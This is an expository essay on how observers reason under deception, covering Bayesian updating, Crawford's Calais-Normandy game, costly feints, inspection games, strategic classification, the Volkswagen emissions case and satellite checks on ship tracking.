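Suppose an observer watches 1,000 similar sites, 200 of which contain secret preparations. Its sensor detects unhidden preparations 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of idle sites. The sensor detects nothing at one site, and the observer wants to know how likely that site is to be active.

A trusting observer, who assumes that nobody hides anything, expects the sensor to stay quiet at 20 of the 200 active sites and 760 of the 800 idle ones. The observer therefore puts the chance that a quiet site is active at 20 in 780, or about 2.6 per cent.

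But suppose the adversary hides the work at 80 per cent of active sites, so well that the sensor never reacts to it. A wary observer who knows this counts 160 hidden sites, plus 4 unhidden ones that the sensor missed by chance. So 164 of the 924 quiet sites are active, or 17.7 per cent. The observer is not fooled, but it has learned almost nothing from the sensor's silence, because its estimate started at 20 per cent.

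Hiding also makes alarms less useful. Only 40 active sites are now unhidden. The sensor detects 36 of them and still gives 40 false alarms, so after an alarm the wary observer puts the chance of preparations at 36 out of 76, or 47 per cent. The trusting observer would put it at 82 per cent. If the wary observer inspects only sites that are more likely active than not, it will never inspect any, because no reading raises its estimate above 50 per cent. The sensor is therefore worthless for this decision, even though it works as its makers intended.

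Hiding deprives the wary observer of information, but it misleads the trusting observer. Summed over all 1,000 sites, the wary observer's estimates give the correct total of 200 active sites, while the trusting observer's give only 86. The general rule, used in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), is that a rational observer's beliefs, averaged over all the evidence it might receive, must equal the belief it started with. Hiding can move the wary observer's possible beliefs closer to 20 per cent, but it cannot change their average. The trusting observer's average falls to about 9 per cent because it is wrong about how the evidence arises.

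The wary observer's advantage depends on knowing the 80 per cent figure. If it thought the adversary hid only 30 per cent of such work, it would put the chance of preparations at a quiet site at about 9 per cent, half the correct figure. The observer cannot learn the right number from the sensor, which gives 76 alarms across 1,000 sites but would give about the same number if only 31 sites were active and nobody was hiding anything. To distinguish these cases, the observer needs evidence from another source, such as a defector or a surprise inspection.

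### Steering a rational observer

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the rule about averages is the only limit that rationality puts on a persuader who can design the evidence. In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly.

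With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation leads to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge, who knows this, sees an even chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty and convicts all 60.

The same arithmetic applies to a suspect who wants to be cleared. Suppose an observer thinks a state is 70 per cent likely to be cheating, and will accuse it only if cheating is more likely than not. If the state could design an inspection that always cleared it when it was innocent and cleared it three times in seven when it was guilty, the observer would clear it 60 per cent of the time. The observer would know that, on average, half of those clearances were wrong.

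The example assumes that the persuader fixes the design of the investigation in advance and cannot conceal or alter the result. A state that negotiates which buildings inspectors may enter has some control over that design. If it can also remove evidence the night before an inspection, it has more freedom, but the observer has more reason to discount what the inspectors find.

A rational observer can also end up further from the truth in a particular case. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another that left the receiver with more accurate beliefs. By that definition, hiding an active site deceives even the wary observer. If the adversary had left the work uncovered, the sensor would probably have sounded an alarm and raised the observer's estimate of the chance of preparations to 47 per cent, but hiding the work leaves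 it at 17.7 per cent. Sobel points out that a rational receiver is not deceived on average and knows that such cases will occur. But an observer with an estimate of 17.7 per cent is uncertain rather than misled, because it is not confident of anything false.

### Calais or Normandy, when lies are free

So far the adversary's rate of hiding has been fixed. A real adversary chooses it, and both the adversary and the observer act on what they expect the other to do. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) studies this problem using a much simplified version of the choice behind Operation Fortitude.

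The Allies attack either Calais or Normandy, and the Germans defend one of them. The Allies gain nothing if they attack the defended place. If the place they attack is undefended, they gain 1 at Normandy and a larger amount, a, at Calais, because Calais is the better place to land. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

| Allied gain | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
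| Allies attack Calais | a (more than 1) | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Before the attack, the Allies send a message, "Calais" or "Normandy", that uses none of their resources and does not commit them to attacking there. Crawford treats Fortitude's dummy army as roughly this kind of message.

If both sides are fully rational, and each knows that the other is, the Germans learn nothing from the message. Suppose the Allies were more likely to say "Calais" when they planned to land in Normandy. The Germans would then respond to "Calais" by moving their defence to Normandy, which would help them and therefore hurt the Allies. The Allies would do better to choose their message by tossing a coin. The same argument rules out any other useful link between the message and the plan, so the Germans ignore it.

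Each side must then make itself unpredictable. If the Germans always defended Calais, the Allies would always attack Normandy, and the Germans would want to switch. The situation is stable only when the Germans defend each place just often enough that the Allies gain equally from attacking either:

a × (chance that the Germans defend Normandy) = 1 × (chance that they defend Calais)

The two chances add up to 1, so the Germans defend Normandy with probability 1/(1+a). By similar reasoning the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1+a). The Allies' average gain, which game theorists call the value of the game, is a/(1+a).

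With a = 1.4, the Germans defend Calais 58 per cent of the time and the Allies attack it only 42 per cent of the time, although Calais is the better target. The value of the game is 0.58. The Allies find their chosen target undefended 51 per cent of the time without deceiving anyone. A surprise attack therefore does not prove that the victim believed something false, because the victim may have guarded against the right possibilities in the right proportions and been unlucky.

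### Why some credulous players make lying pay

The analysis so far does not explain why the Allies carried out Fortitude. Crawford's later lecture, *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), adds another puzzle. If the Allies expected the Germans to believe a lie, they could have faked a threat to Normandy and taken Calais, the more valuable target.

Crawford's answer is to add players who follow simple rules. Some attackers tell the truth and others lie. Some defenders are believers, who take the message literally, and others are inverters, who assume the opposite. Inverters are suspicious but no harder to fool than believers. Crawford's example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a general lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and is caught.

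In the model, the simple attackers all attack Calais, whatever they say. A liar expects the defender to believe the message and goes for the larger prize. A truthful attacker may be honest, or may expect not to be believed. Rational players know how common each type is, but not which type they are facing.

Suppose that 45 per cent of defenders are believers, 15 per cent are inverters and 40 per cent are rational. Among attackers, 60 per cent are liars, 20 per cent tell the truth and 20 per cent are rational. If a = 1.4, a rational attacker has two attractive lies:

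- It can say "Normandy" and attack Calais. Only the believers will be in the wrong place, so its average gain is 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63.
- It can say "Calais" and attack Normandy. The believers will be in the wrong place, and so will the rational defenders, so its average gain is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85.

Both lies beat 0.58, the value when everyone is rational, and the lie that resembles Fortitude is the better one.

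When the rational defenders hear "Calais", the attacker is equally likely to be a truthful one heading there or a rational one heading for Normandy. Defending Calais would lose them 1 half the time, an average of 0.5, while defending Normandy would lose them 1.4 half the time, an average of 0.7. They therefore defend Calais even though they know there is an even chance that the message is a trick, and they lose when it is.

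Crawford (2001), in slides presenting the model, gives three conditions for this outcome:

1. Believers outnumber inverters, so that a lie works better than the truth.
2. a × (share of believers) + (share of inverters) is less than 1. Otherwise there are so many believers that the attacker does better to fool them about Calais.
3. The share of rational attackers is less than a × (share of truthful attackers). Otherwise the message "Calais" is so often a trick that rational defenders stop guarding Calais every time they hear it.

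In one of Crawford's examples, a is 1.4, believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars are three times as common as truthful attackers. The conditions hold if fewer than 58 per cent of defenders are believers and fewer than 26 per cent of attackers are rational. If more than 58 per cent of defenders are believers, a rational attacker feints at Normandy and attacks Calais. If rational players are common enough on both sides, lying no longer gives the attacker an advantage, and even believers lose no more on average than they would if nobody sent messages. Credulous observers are therefore safer when most other observers, and most deceivers, are rational.

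Some evidence suggests that real people resemble the simple types. Crawford's lecture describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while in one version the sender did best if the receiver's choice was two too high. Fully rational receivers would have ignored the message and always chosen 3. In practice the messages contained some truth, but receivers trusted them more than was justified. *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-receiver Games* (Landi and Colucci, 2006) presents a related model in which a group of receivers decides by majority vote. Its results are again consistent with successful attempts to mislead the group.

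Crawford's model explains why lying to a rational enemy can make sense, but it does not show that the Germans of 1944 reasoned like its rational defenders. Their trust in Garbo suggests they were closer to believers.

### When a feint costs something

A bombing raid flown to deceive uses far more resources than a dummy tank, so it is less accurate to call it a free lie. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) study lies that use up resources. In one of their examples, a group of American oil producers in the 1870s paid for fake land surveys so that the Standard Oil trust would not learn the route of their pipeline and block it.

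In the simplest version of their model, an attacker divides one army between two places, only one of which matters. The defender has an army of the same size but does not know which place matters. It receives one signal, naming the place that seems to have the larger attacking force, and then divides its own army. The attacker's result is its force at the place that matters minus the defender's force there. Troops sent to the other place can help the attacker only by fooling the defender.

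Because feints use troops, the signal carries some information even between rational players. If the defender ignored it, the attacker would stop feinting. The signal would then point to the real attack, and the defender would be foolish to ignore it.

Hendricks and McAfee classify sensors as poor or good by comparing them with a benchmark sensor, whose chance of indicating a place equals that place's share of the army. If 30 per cent of the troops are at one place, the benchmark has a 30 per cent chance of indicating it. A poor sensor indicates the place with the smaller force more often than the benchmark does, and a good sensor indicates it less often. If the whole army is at one place, all of these sensors indicate that place with certainty.

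Against a poor sensor, a small detachment can turn a certain signal into nearly a coin toss, and sending more troops adds little. The attacker therefore always feints with less than half its army.

A small decoy force is almost useless against a good sensor, because the sensor will still detect where the main force is. To produce a false signal, the attacker has to send more than half its army to the wrong place and make the real attack with the rest. If it did this every time, the defender would go to the place the signal didn't indicate, so the attacker sometimes makes a large feint and sometimes sends everything to the real target. In a similar American football play, the blockers and running backs all move one way while the quarterback runs the other way alone with the ball.

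### How a better sensor can help the attacker

Improving an already good sensor helps the attacker, who can then mislead it more often with fewer troops in the wrong place. Suppose the old sensor indicates the wrong place 90 per cent of the time when 70 per cent of the army is there. Suppose the new one does so 95 per cent of the time when only 60 per cent is there, because it is better at recognising the larger force.

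1. A feint now costs less. The attacker keeps 40 per cent of its army for the real attack, up from 30 per cent, and the false signal is more reliable.
2. If the defender went on trusting the signal as much as before, the attacker would do better to feint every time. The signal would then usually be false.
3. The defender must therefore trust the signal less and keep more of its army at the other place. It has to do this just enough that the attacker gains equally from a feint and from an all-out attack.
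4. This caution helps the attacker even when it isn't feinting. An all-out attack produces a correct signal, but the defender now sends fewer troops in response.

Hendricks and McAfee give a formula for the share of the defender's army that goes to the named place:

share = 1/2 + (1 − x) / (2 × (1 − p))

Here x is the share of the attacker's army that makes the real attack during a feint, and p is the chance that the sensor indicates the right place despite the feint. For the old sensor, x is 0.3 and p is 0.1, which gives 89 per cent. For the new one, x is 0.4 and p is 0.05, which gives 82 per cent. An all-out attack leaves the attacker ahead by 1 minus this figure, which is 0.11 with the old sensor and 0.18 with the new one. The table adds the cases that Hendricks and McAfee work out at the extremes and at the dividing line.

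| Sensor | Attacker's feint | Defender's army at the named place | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost useless | Tiny, every time | 50% | 0.50 |
| Middling (the dividing line) | Any size works equally well | 100% | 0 |
| Good (old sensor) | 70% of the army, sometimes | 89% | 0.11 |
| Better (new sensor) | 60% of the army, sometimes | 82% | 0.18 |
| Almost perfect | Just over half the army, sometimes | 75% | 0.25 |

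The attacker does worst against a sensor of middling accuracy, but it does much better against an almost useless sensor than against an almost perfect one. The model therefore gives the observer no reason to prefer a useless sensor.

In this model, a better sensor shows more accurately which force is larger, but not which place matters. If a spy read the attack plan and reported it, a large feint would not fool the defender. The result also does not hold for deception in general. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that better outside information can leave a receiver worse off when honest disclosure is costly for the sender, but not when concealment or falsification is. Their models concern senders who disclose or falsify evidence, not armies that divide their forces.

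Hendricks and McAfee class the Normandy invasion as a case of a poor sensor, which fits because the Germans made few flights over England. Crawford objects that the fake army cost little compared with the real one, so the model's costly feints describe it poorly. He also objects that the model treats Calais and Normandy alike, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais rather than at Normandy. But the Allies also sent real bombers to the Pas de Calais, which was a costly feint. Fortitude combined low-cost and costly deception, so neither model fully describes it.

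### What the observer has to know already

In these games the observer knows what its adversary wants. Suppose the Germans in Crawford's game thought an undefended Calais was worth 3 to the Allies, when it was worth only 1.4. They would defend Calais 75 per cent of the time. The Allies could then attack Normandy every time and gain 0.75 on average instead of 0.58, without sending any message. American analysts may have misjudged Indian leaders' priorities in this way in 1998.

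The games also take place only once. In a longer relationship, a deceiver can build trust before exploiting it. Crawford's lecture describes an earlier model by Sobel in which an enemy tells the truth until a sufficiently important chance to lie comes along, much as MI5 used Garbo. Repetition can also help the observer, but only if the observer eventually learns which reports were false. Changing the order of moves also changes the game, as when an observer announces its inspection rules in advance and keeps to them.

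The most demanding assumption is that the observer has a complete list of what might happen. Bayes' rule divides probability among the possibilities on the list. A trick with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a trick that nobody has thought of is not on the list. The trusting observer at the start did its arithmetic correctly. It reached 2.6 per cent because its list left out hiding, and nothing in the calculation revealed the omission.

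Silence is also harder to interpret when the observer has not imagined every possibility. Suppose a state can withhold its records from inspectors but cannot forge them. If the inspectors know that a logbook exists, they will suspect the worst when the state does not produce it, so a state with a clean logbook will show it. Economists who model such games find that this suspicion can lead states to disclose all their evidence. The suspicion may never arise if the inspectors have not heard of the logbook, because they do not notice that anything is missing.

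The trick behind the Cuban leaks of 1962 would have been hard to anticipate. An analyst who expected only lies from Cuban intelligence could have reasoned perfectly about how often refugees were wrong and still discarded the true reports.

A careful observer can set aside some probability for tricks it has not thought of, which keeps it from becoming certain. But to update that probability by Bayes' rule, it would have to estimate how likely its evidence would be if such a trick were under way, and it has no good basis for that estimate.

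## Can an observer publish its methods and still learn the truth?

Cryptographers have long planned for an enemy who knows their methods. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret setting for a particular message. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

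Kerckhoffs's principle puts all the secrecy in the key because the key is the easiest part to replace. An army that issues thousands of cipher machines will sooner or later lose one, and it can change a key in minutes but needs years to design a new machine.

A satellite also takes years to replace, and spies sold the secrets of several. An observer who wants to follow Kerckhoffs needs a secret that it can keep, that it can change easily, and that makes the rest of its method safe to reveal. The best candidate is a random choice, such as which site inspectors will visit or when a sensor will look. This is a weaker secret than a good cipher key, which has too many possible values to guess. A state guessing whether inspectors will come tomorrow has only two options and will often be right, so the observer has to make sure that a wrong guess has serious consequences.

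### Announcing the odds of an inspection

Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control, using models now called inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of these models in auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

Suppose a state gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 9 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it obeys. Inspectors come with probability p and always find a violation. A state that cheats can then expect

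1 × (1 − p) − 9 × p = 1 − 10p

This is negative once p is above 10 per cent, so inspectors who come slightly more often than one day in ten deter cheating, even if the state knows the odds. If they find only half the violations when they come, they need to come on more than 20 per cent of days.

Announcing the odds can even help the inspectors. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this in the 1960s, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, simplified and extended the argument. It depends on the inspectors' own costs, for which these figures will serve:

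| Inspectors' loss | State obeys | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| They inspect | 1 | 4 |
| They stay at home | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the inspectors announce nothing. If the state always obeyed, the inspectors would save money by staying home, and the state would then start to cheat. The situation is stable only if both sides are unpredictable. The inspectors then come 10 per cent of the time, and the state cheats one time in seven, just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. The inspectors lose 1.43 on average.

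Now suppose the inspectors publicly bind themselves to inspect with a probability just above 10 per cent. The state then does best to obey every time, and the inspectors' average loss falls to about 0.1. They make almost exactly as many visits as before, but the cheating stops because they can no longer skip visits when the state seems to be obeying.

The commitment has to be credible. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel", or another random device with verifiable odds, to decide in each period whether to inspect. If the inspectors announce a 10 per cent chance of inspection but save money by going only 5 per cent of the time, a state that finds out will cheat.

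The benefit also depends on the two sides sharing some interest. Here both would rather the state obey than cheat and be caught. In Crawford's game of Calais and Normandy, any German gain was an Allied loss, so an announcement could not have improved the German position. It would not have hurt the Germans either, because if they had published their 58 per cent chance of defending Calais and then drawn lots in secret, the Allies could still have gained no more than 0.58 on average.

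### When the inspectors can run out of visits

Many agreements limit the number of inspections. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The inspected state can count the visits, so it knows when none are left.

In von Stengel's version with an announced random rule, the state obeys as long as any visits remain and cheats once the inspectors have used them up. Take ten periods, the same gain of 1 and penalty of 9, and a state that wants to cheat once. With a single visit available, the inspectors should come with probability 1/19 in the first period, 1/18 in the second if they have not yet come, and so on. His formula gives the chance that the state eventually gets a safe opportunity:

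| Visits allowed in ten periods | Chance of a safe violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 4% |

A second or third visit is very valuable because it protects the periods after the first visit. But a fixed quota is a poor way to use visits. If inspectors drew lots afresh in every period, with a chance of a visit just above 10 per cent, they would also use about one visit in ten periods on average, and the state would never know it was safe. A treaty would have to allow the inspectors a reserve of visits, since there is a 7 per cent chance that the draw would call for three or more in ten periods.

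Random selection also covers only the items on the inspector's list. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) begins from the possibility that someone has tampered with the collection from which the inspector draws samples. Syria never declared its reactor at Al Kibar, so random selection among declared sites would never have picked it.

### A sensor that looks at random

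The same reasoning applies to a sensor that can watch a site only 5 per cent of the time, roughly the share of the day when camera satellites could photograph India's test range in daylight in 1998. Suppose a secret project needs 60 work sessions in the open, each short enough to fit between two looks. If the hider knows the sensor's schedule, the sensor records none of them.

If the looks are random and independent, each session has a 95 per cent chance of going unseen. The chance that all 60 go unseen is 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent, so the sensor detects about 95 per cent of such projects with the same amount of watching. It would detect only 5 per cent of projects that needed a single session and about half of those that needed 14, so random observation works much better against long projects than short ones.

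The looks have to be independent, because a sensor that watched at the same randomly chosen hour every day would become predictable within a week. The 95 per cent figure also assumes that analysts can identify a work session from one look. If they recognised the work in only one of every ten sessions the sensor recorded, they would catch 26 per cent of the projects. India's engineers tried to make their work look routine so that analysts would not recognise it.

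For a random schedule to work, the hider must also learn of each look too late to react. Colonel Kaushik's regiment returned its heavy equipment to the same place before dawn, and a crew with an hour's warning of an aircraft could do something similar. Satellites in fixed orbits cannot follow a random schedule, but aircraft and inspectors can. The seismic network that listens for nuclear tests does not need a random schedule because it records continuously.

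### Rules that people can prepare for

A random draw hides when and where the observer looks, but not how it judges what it finds. Publishing the rule for judging encourages people to produce evidence that satisfies it, a problem computer scientists call strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models an observer that publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on measured features. People then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than what they must give up to make the change.

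Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and only those with an honest score of 60 or more will repay. Anyone can add up to 10 points by opening and closing accounts, which doesn't make them more reliable. If the bank publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more will pass. If it publishes a pass mark of 70, all the reliable applicants and no one else can reach it, so the bank judges everyone correctly. However, reliable applicants with honest scores below 70 have to waste effort on their accounts.

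If the bank kept the mark of 70 secret as well, a reliable applicant with 63 points who guessed that the mark was 60 would change nothing and be refused. The higher mark worked because the bank could predict how people would respond, and people who are guessing are harder to predict.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measured this effect with 20,222 loan records from the American lending site Prosper. They simulated applicants who either knew the rule or had to infer it from other people's results. An ordinary rule was 84 per cent accurate when nobody gamed it, and a rule designed to withstand gaming was about as accurate when applicants knew it. Keeping that second rule secret lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096 results.

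Secrecy can also help the observer, but Ghalme and colleagues show when it must do harm. Suppose the public version of a rule misjudges 4 per cent of people. Secrecy can correct at most those 4 per cent. If it changes the verdict for more than 8 per cent, more than 4 per cent must be new mistakes, so the observer is worse off.

A secret rule may not stay secret. Hardt and colleagues warned that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues describe a German project that collected volunteers' credit records to reconstruct the credit agency SCHUFA's secret formula.

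These results apply only partly to surveillance, because secrecy does harm largely when honest people fail to prove their case. Like the reliable borrower, a government with nothing to hide needs to know which records will satisfy the inspectors. But the inspectors lose nothing by confusing a government that is building a secret weapon. This suggests that an observer should be more willing to publish what would clear a suspect than what would expose one.

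### Trusting easily faked evidence a little less

An observer who must publish its rule can still choose how much each kind of evidence counts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight to put on evidence that people can inflate. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by a score. The owners can raise their scores without improving their sites, and some are better at this than others. The more weight the engine puts on the score, the harder they try:

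observed score = true quality + weight × gaming ability

If every owner inflated the score equally, the engine could subtract the same amount from each. It cannot do this because it does not know which owners are good at gaming. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, and the engine makes the best correction for the average amount of gaming, its average squared error is

(1 − weight)² + weight⁴

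The (1 − weight)² is the error from making too little use of the score, and the weight⁴ is the error from gaming.

| How the engine chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| It assumes that nobody games | 1 | 1.00 |
| It keeps re-estimating from new data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| It commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

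An engine that assumes honesty does no better than one that ignores the score. Re-estimating the weight removes most of the error, and committing to a slightly lower weight removes a little more, because owners then have less reason to game the score. The commitment is hard to keep because the scores become more reliable at the lower weight of 0.59. An engine that used only the new data would raise the weight to 0.74, and the gaming would return. Inspectors make the same mistake when they skip visits because a state has been behaving well.

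The result assumes that the observer cares about quality and not about gaming ability itself. Under that assumption, it fits the American experience in India. After the 1995 protest, Indian engineers knew that analysts looked for cables and vehicle movements at the test range, so those signs deserved less weight than before, though still some.

Finding the best rule can be much harder than this example suggests. Hardt and colleagues proved that when the effort or expense of changing features follows no simple pattern, finding even a nearly best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than similar rules. An observer may therefore have to publish a rule without knowing how good it is.

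### Publishing part of a rule

Recent work examines observers that reveal only part of their method, or reveal it late. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model people who are judged by a secret rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules, as university applicants do when they study earlier years' admission marks. In the worst cases, secrecy multiplies the observer's mistakes by factors that include 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of its weight that an older rule keeps with each new round. If each rule counts for 90 per cent as much as the one after it, this factor is about 10.

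*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies an observer who picks a rule at random for each person. It builds on an earlier proof that the observer does better to reveal the chosen rule before the person responds. If the observer hides the rule, its mistakes can exceed those of the best fixed rule by an amount proportional to the number of people judged, but revealing the rule allows the excess per person to shrink towards zero.

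This can be reconciled with the inspection games, where revealing the randomly drawn date would defeat the inspectors. The two observers differ in how well they can do with a public rule. Hutton and colleagues compare their observer with the best fixed rule that everyone knows, and a good pass mark works even when it is public. A state that knows the inspection date, however, can cheat on another day.

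An observer can choose a middle course between full secrecy and full disclosure by publishing several possible rules and using one of them. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces that a job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so a candidate who wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for both. On artificial data, a rule that took no account of gaming was 62.9 per cent accurate, and the best single public rule was 88.4 per cent accurate. Publishing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5 per cent, and publishing three raised it to 99.2 per cent.

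Those figures assume that people change their features only if the change is certain to work under every possible rule. A desperate cheat might gamble on one of the three rules. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's attempts at manipulation differ substantially from what rational models predict, so the gain in practice could be much smaller.

An observer can also publish the whole rule and check some of the evidence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who narrowly misses the standard. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and being caught in a lie is worth −1, so being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting the loan.

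If the lender checks 5 per cent of claims about assets, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant lies. If it checks 40 per cent, lying costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. Above a threshold of 20 per cent, the lender can keep using a feature that is easy to fake, and disclose that it does, as long as applicants do not know whose claims it will check. Checks sometimes accuse honest people, so more checking is not always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best rate is the lowest one that deters lying.

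### Volkswagen and the published test

A subject that can tell when it is being tested can behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. American regulators measured exhaust emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The company said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

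Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in diesel cars and drive them in normal traffic. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both cars had met the limit in the laboratory. The organisation had hoped to show Europeans that diesel cars could meet strict American standards, and had not been looking for fraud. California's regulators and the EPA then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and it admitted the deception in September 2015.

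Publishing the emission limit did no harm, since manufacturers have to know it. The weakness was that the laboratory test differed from ordinary driving in ways that a car's sensors could easily measure. Choosing cars at random for the same test would not have helped, because the software would have detected the test every time. An observer's secret has to last until the measurement is over, but the software could tell within minutes that the car was being tested on rollers.

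Fines, repairs and compensation cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros. But a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught, and before 2014 regulators did little testing of cars on the road. Within a week of announcing the violation, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions but declined to say what they would be, much as Kerckhoffs would have advised. The European Union made road tests part of its approval of new car types from 2017.

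### Ships that report their own positions

Ship tracking relies even more on the party being watched. Large ships carry an automatic identification system, a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's name and position to prevent collisions. Governments and researchers also use the broadcasts to look for illegal fishing and smuggling. Captains know this, and can switch the transmitter off or make it send a false position.

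Radar satellites can check ships' broadcasts because a steel hull reflects radar in darkness and through cloud, whether or not the ship is broadcasting its true position. Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, combined satellite images with ships' broadcasts for the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as was 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessel activity.

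The gaps also distorted the map of where fishing takes place. Broadcasts suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing. Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space* reports that, in the satellite data, seven of every ten fishing vessels were in Asia and only one was in Europe. Anyone who treated the broadcasts as a fair sample would have been misled, even if every position in them had been true. The missing vessels were not necessarily hiding, since many countries do not require fishing boats to broadcast and receivers miss some signals.

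Comparing the two sources can expose deception as well as denial. A radar echo without a broadcast means a ship is not reporting, while a ship that broadcasts a position where radar finds no echo is likely to be somewhere else. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with Global Fishing Watch, identified false tracks for nearly 100 warships, some of which appeared to sail towards disputed waters. Satellite images of several reported positions showed empty sea. In 2023 The New York Times used satellite images to expose tankers that were loading Russian oil while reporting positions elsewhere.

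The 72 to 76 per cent therefore measures missing tracks, not how common false ones are. A false position also does not prove that the crew lied. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, electronic interference in and around the Persian Gulf disturbed the reported positions of more than 900 ships, according to the shipping data company Windward. The interference came from someone other than the crews, who may have been among its victims.

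Anyone can look up the orbits of the main radar satellites, but this helps a tanker captain less than it helped India's engineers. A crew can switch off a transmitter in a second, but it can't easily hide a 200-metre ship from a passing satellite, so the radar check still works even though it is public.

### What to publish and what to keep back

The cost of publishing each part of a method depends on what a hider could do with it:

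| Part of the method | Cost of publishing it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden, and the penalty | Very low | Neither can deter anyone who does not know it |
| What evidence will clear an innocent party | Low if the evidence is costly to fake | Honest parties need to know what to produce |
| The odds of an inspection | Low, and often a gain | The odds deter if the inspectors keep to them |
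| The position of a sensor that records continuously | Low if the signature is hard to remove | There is no gap in time to exploit |
| The existence of an independent check | Low | It discourages lies in the main channel |
| How much each kind of evidence counts | Moderate | People will inflate whatever counts most |
| Recognition keys that are cheap to remove or fake | High | The hider can change the key and carry on |
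| The time and place of the next look | Very high until it is too late to react | The hider can simply wait |

The time and place of the next observation are the closest equivalent to Kerckhoffs's key, because the observer can change them every day. Recognition keys, the signs analysts use to identify what they see, may take years to replace, and every protest or accusation risks revealing them, as happened when Ambassador Wisner showed a photograph in New Delhi. The observer can keep these signs secret for as long as possible, but its methods should still work once they are known.

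## How have observers caught deceptions, and what does suspicion cost?

An observer that knows it may be deceived still has to work out which part of its evidence is false, and observers have often got this wrong. Barton Whaley, an American researcher, collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception from 1914 to 1968. He classified deceptions by what they misrepresented: the intention to attack, or the attack's time, place, strength or style. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, summarised the results in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981). Some warning existed in every case, but where someone attempted deception, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited something the victim already believed.

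The 91 per cent is probably too high, because Whaley did not draw the cases at random. Historians write about surprises that worked, while a trick the enemy ignored may leave no record. Suppose armies attempt 100 deceptions and half succeed. If historians record nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, a researcher will find 45 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 90 per cent.

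Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, examined 40 randomly chosen battles and estimated that 30 to 53 per cent of operations used deception, where earlier estimates had exceeded 80 per cent. These figures measure how often armies try deception, not how often it works, but the difference suggests that collections of famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

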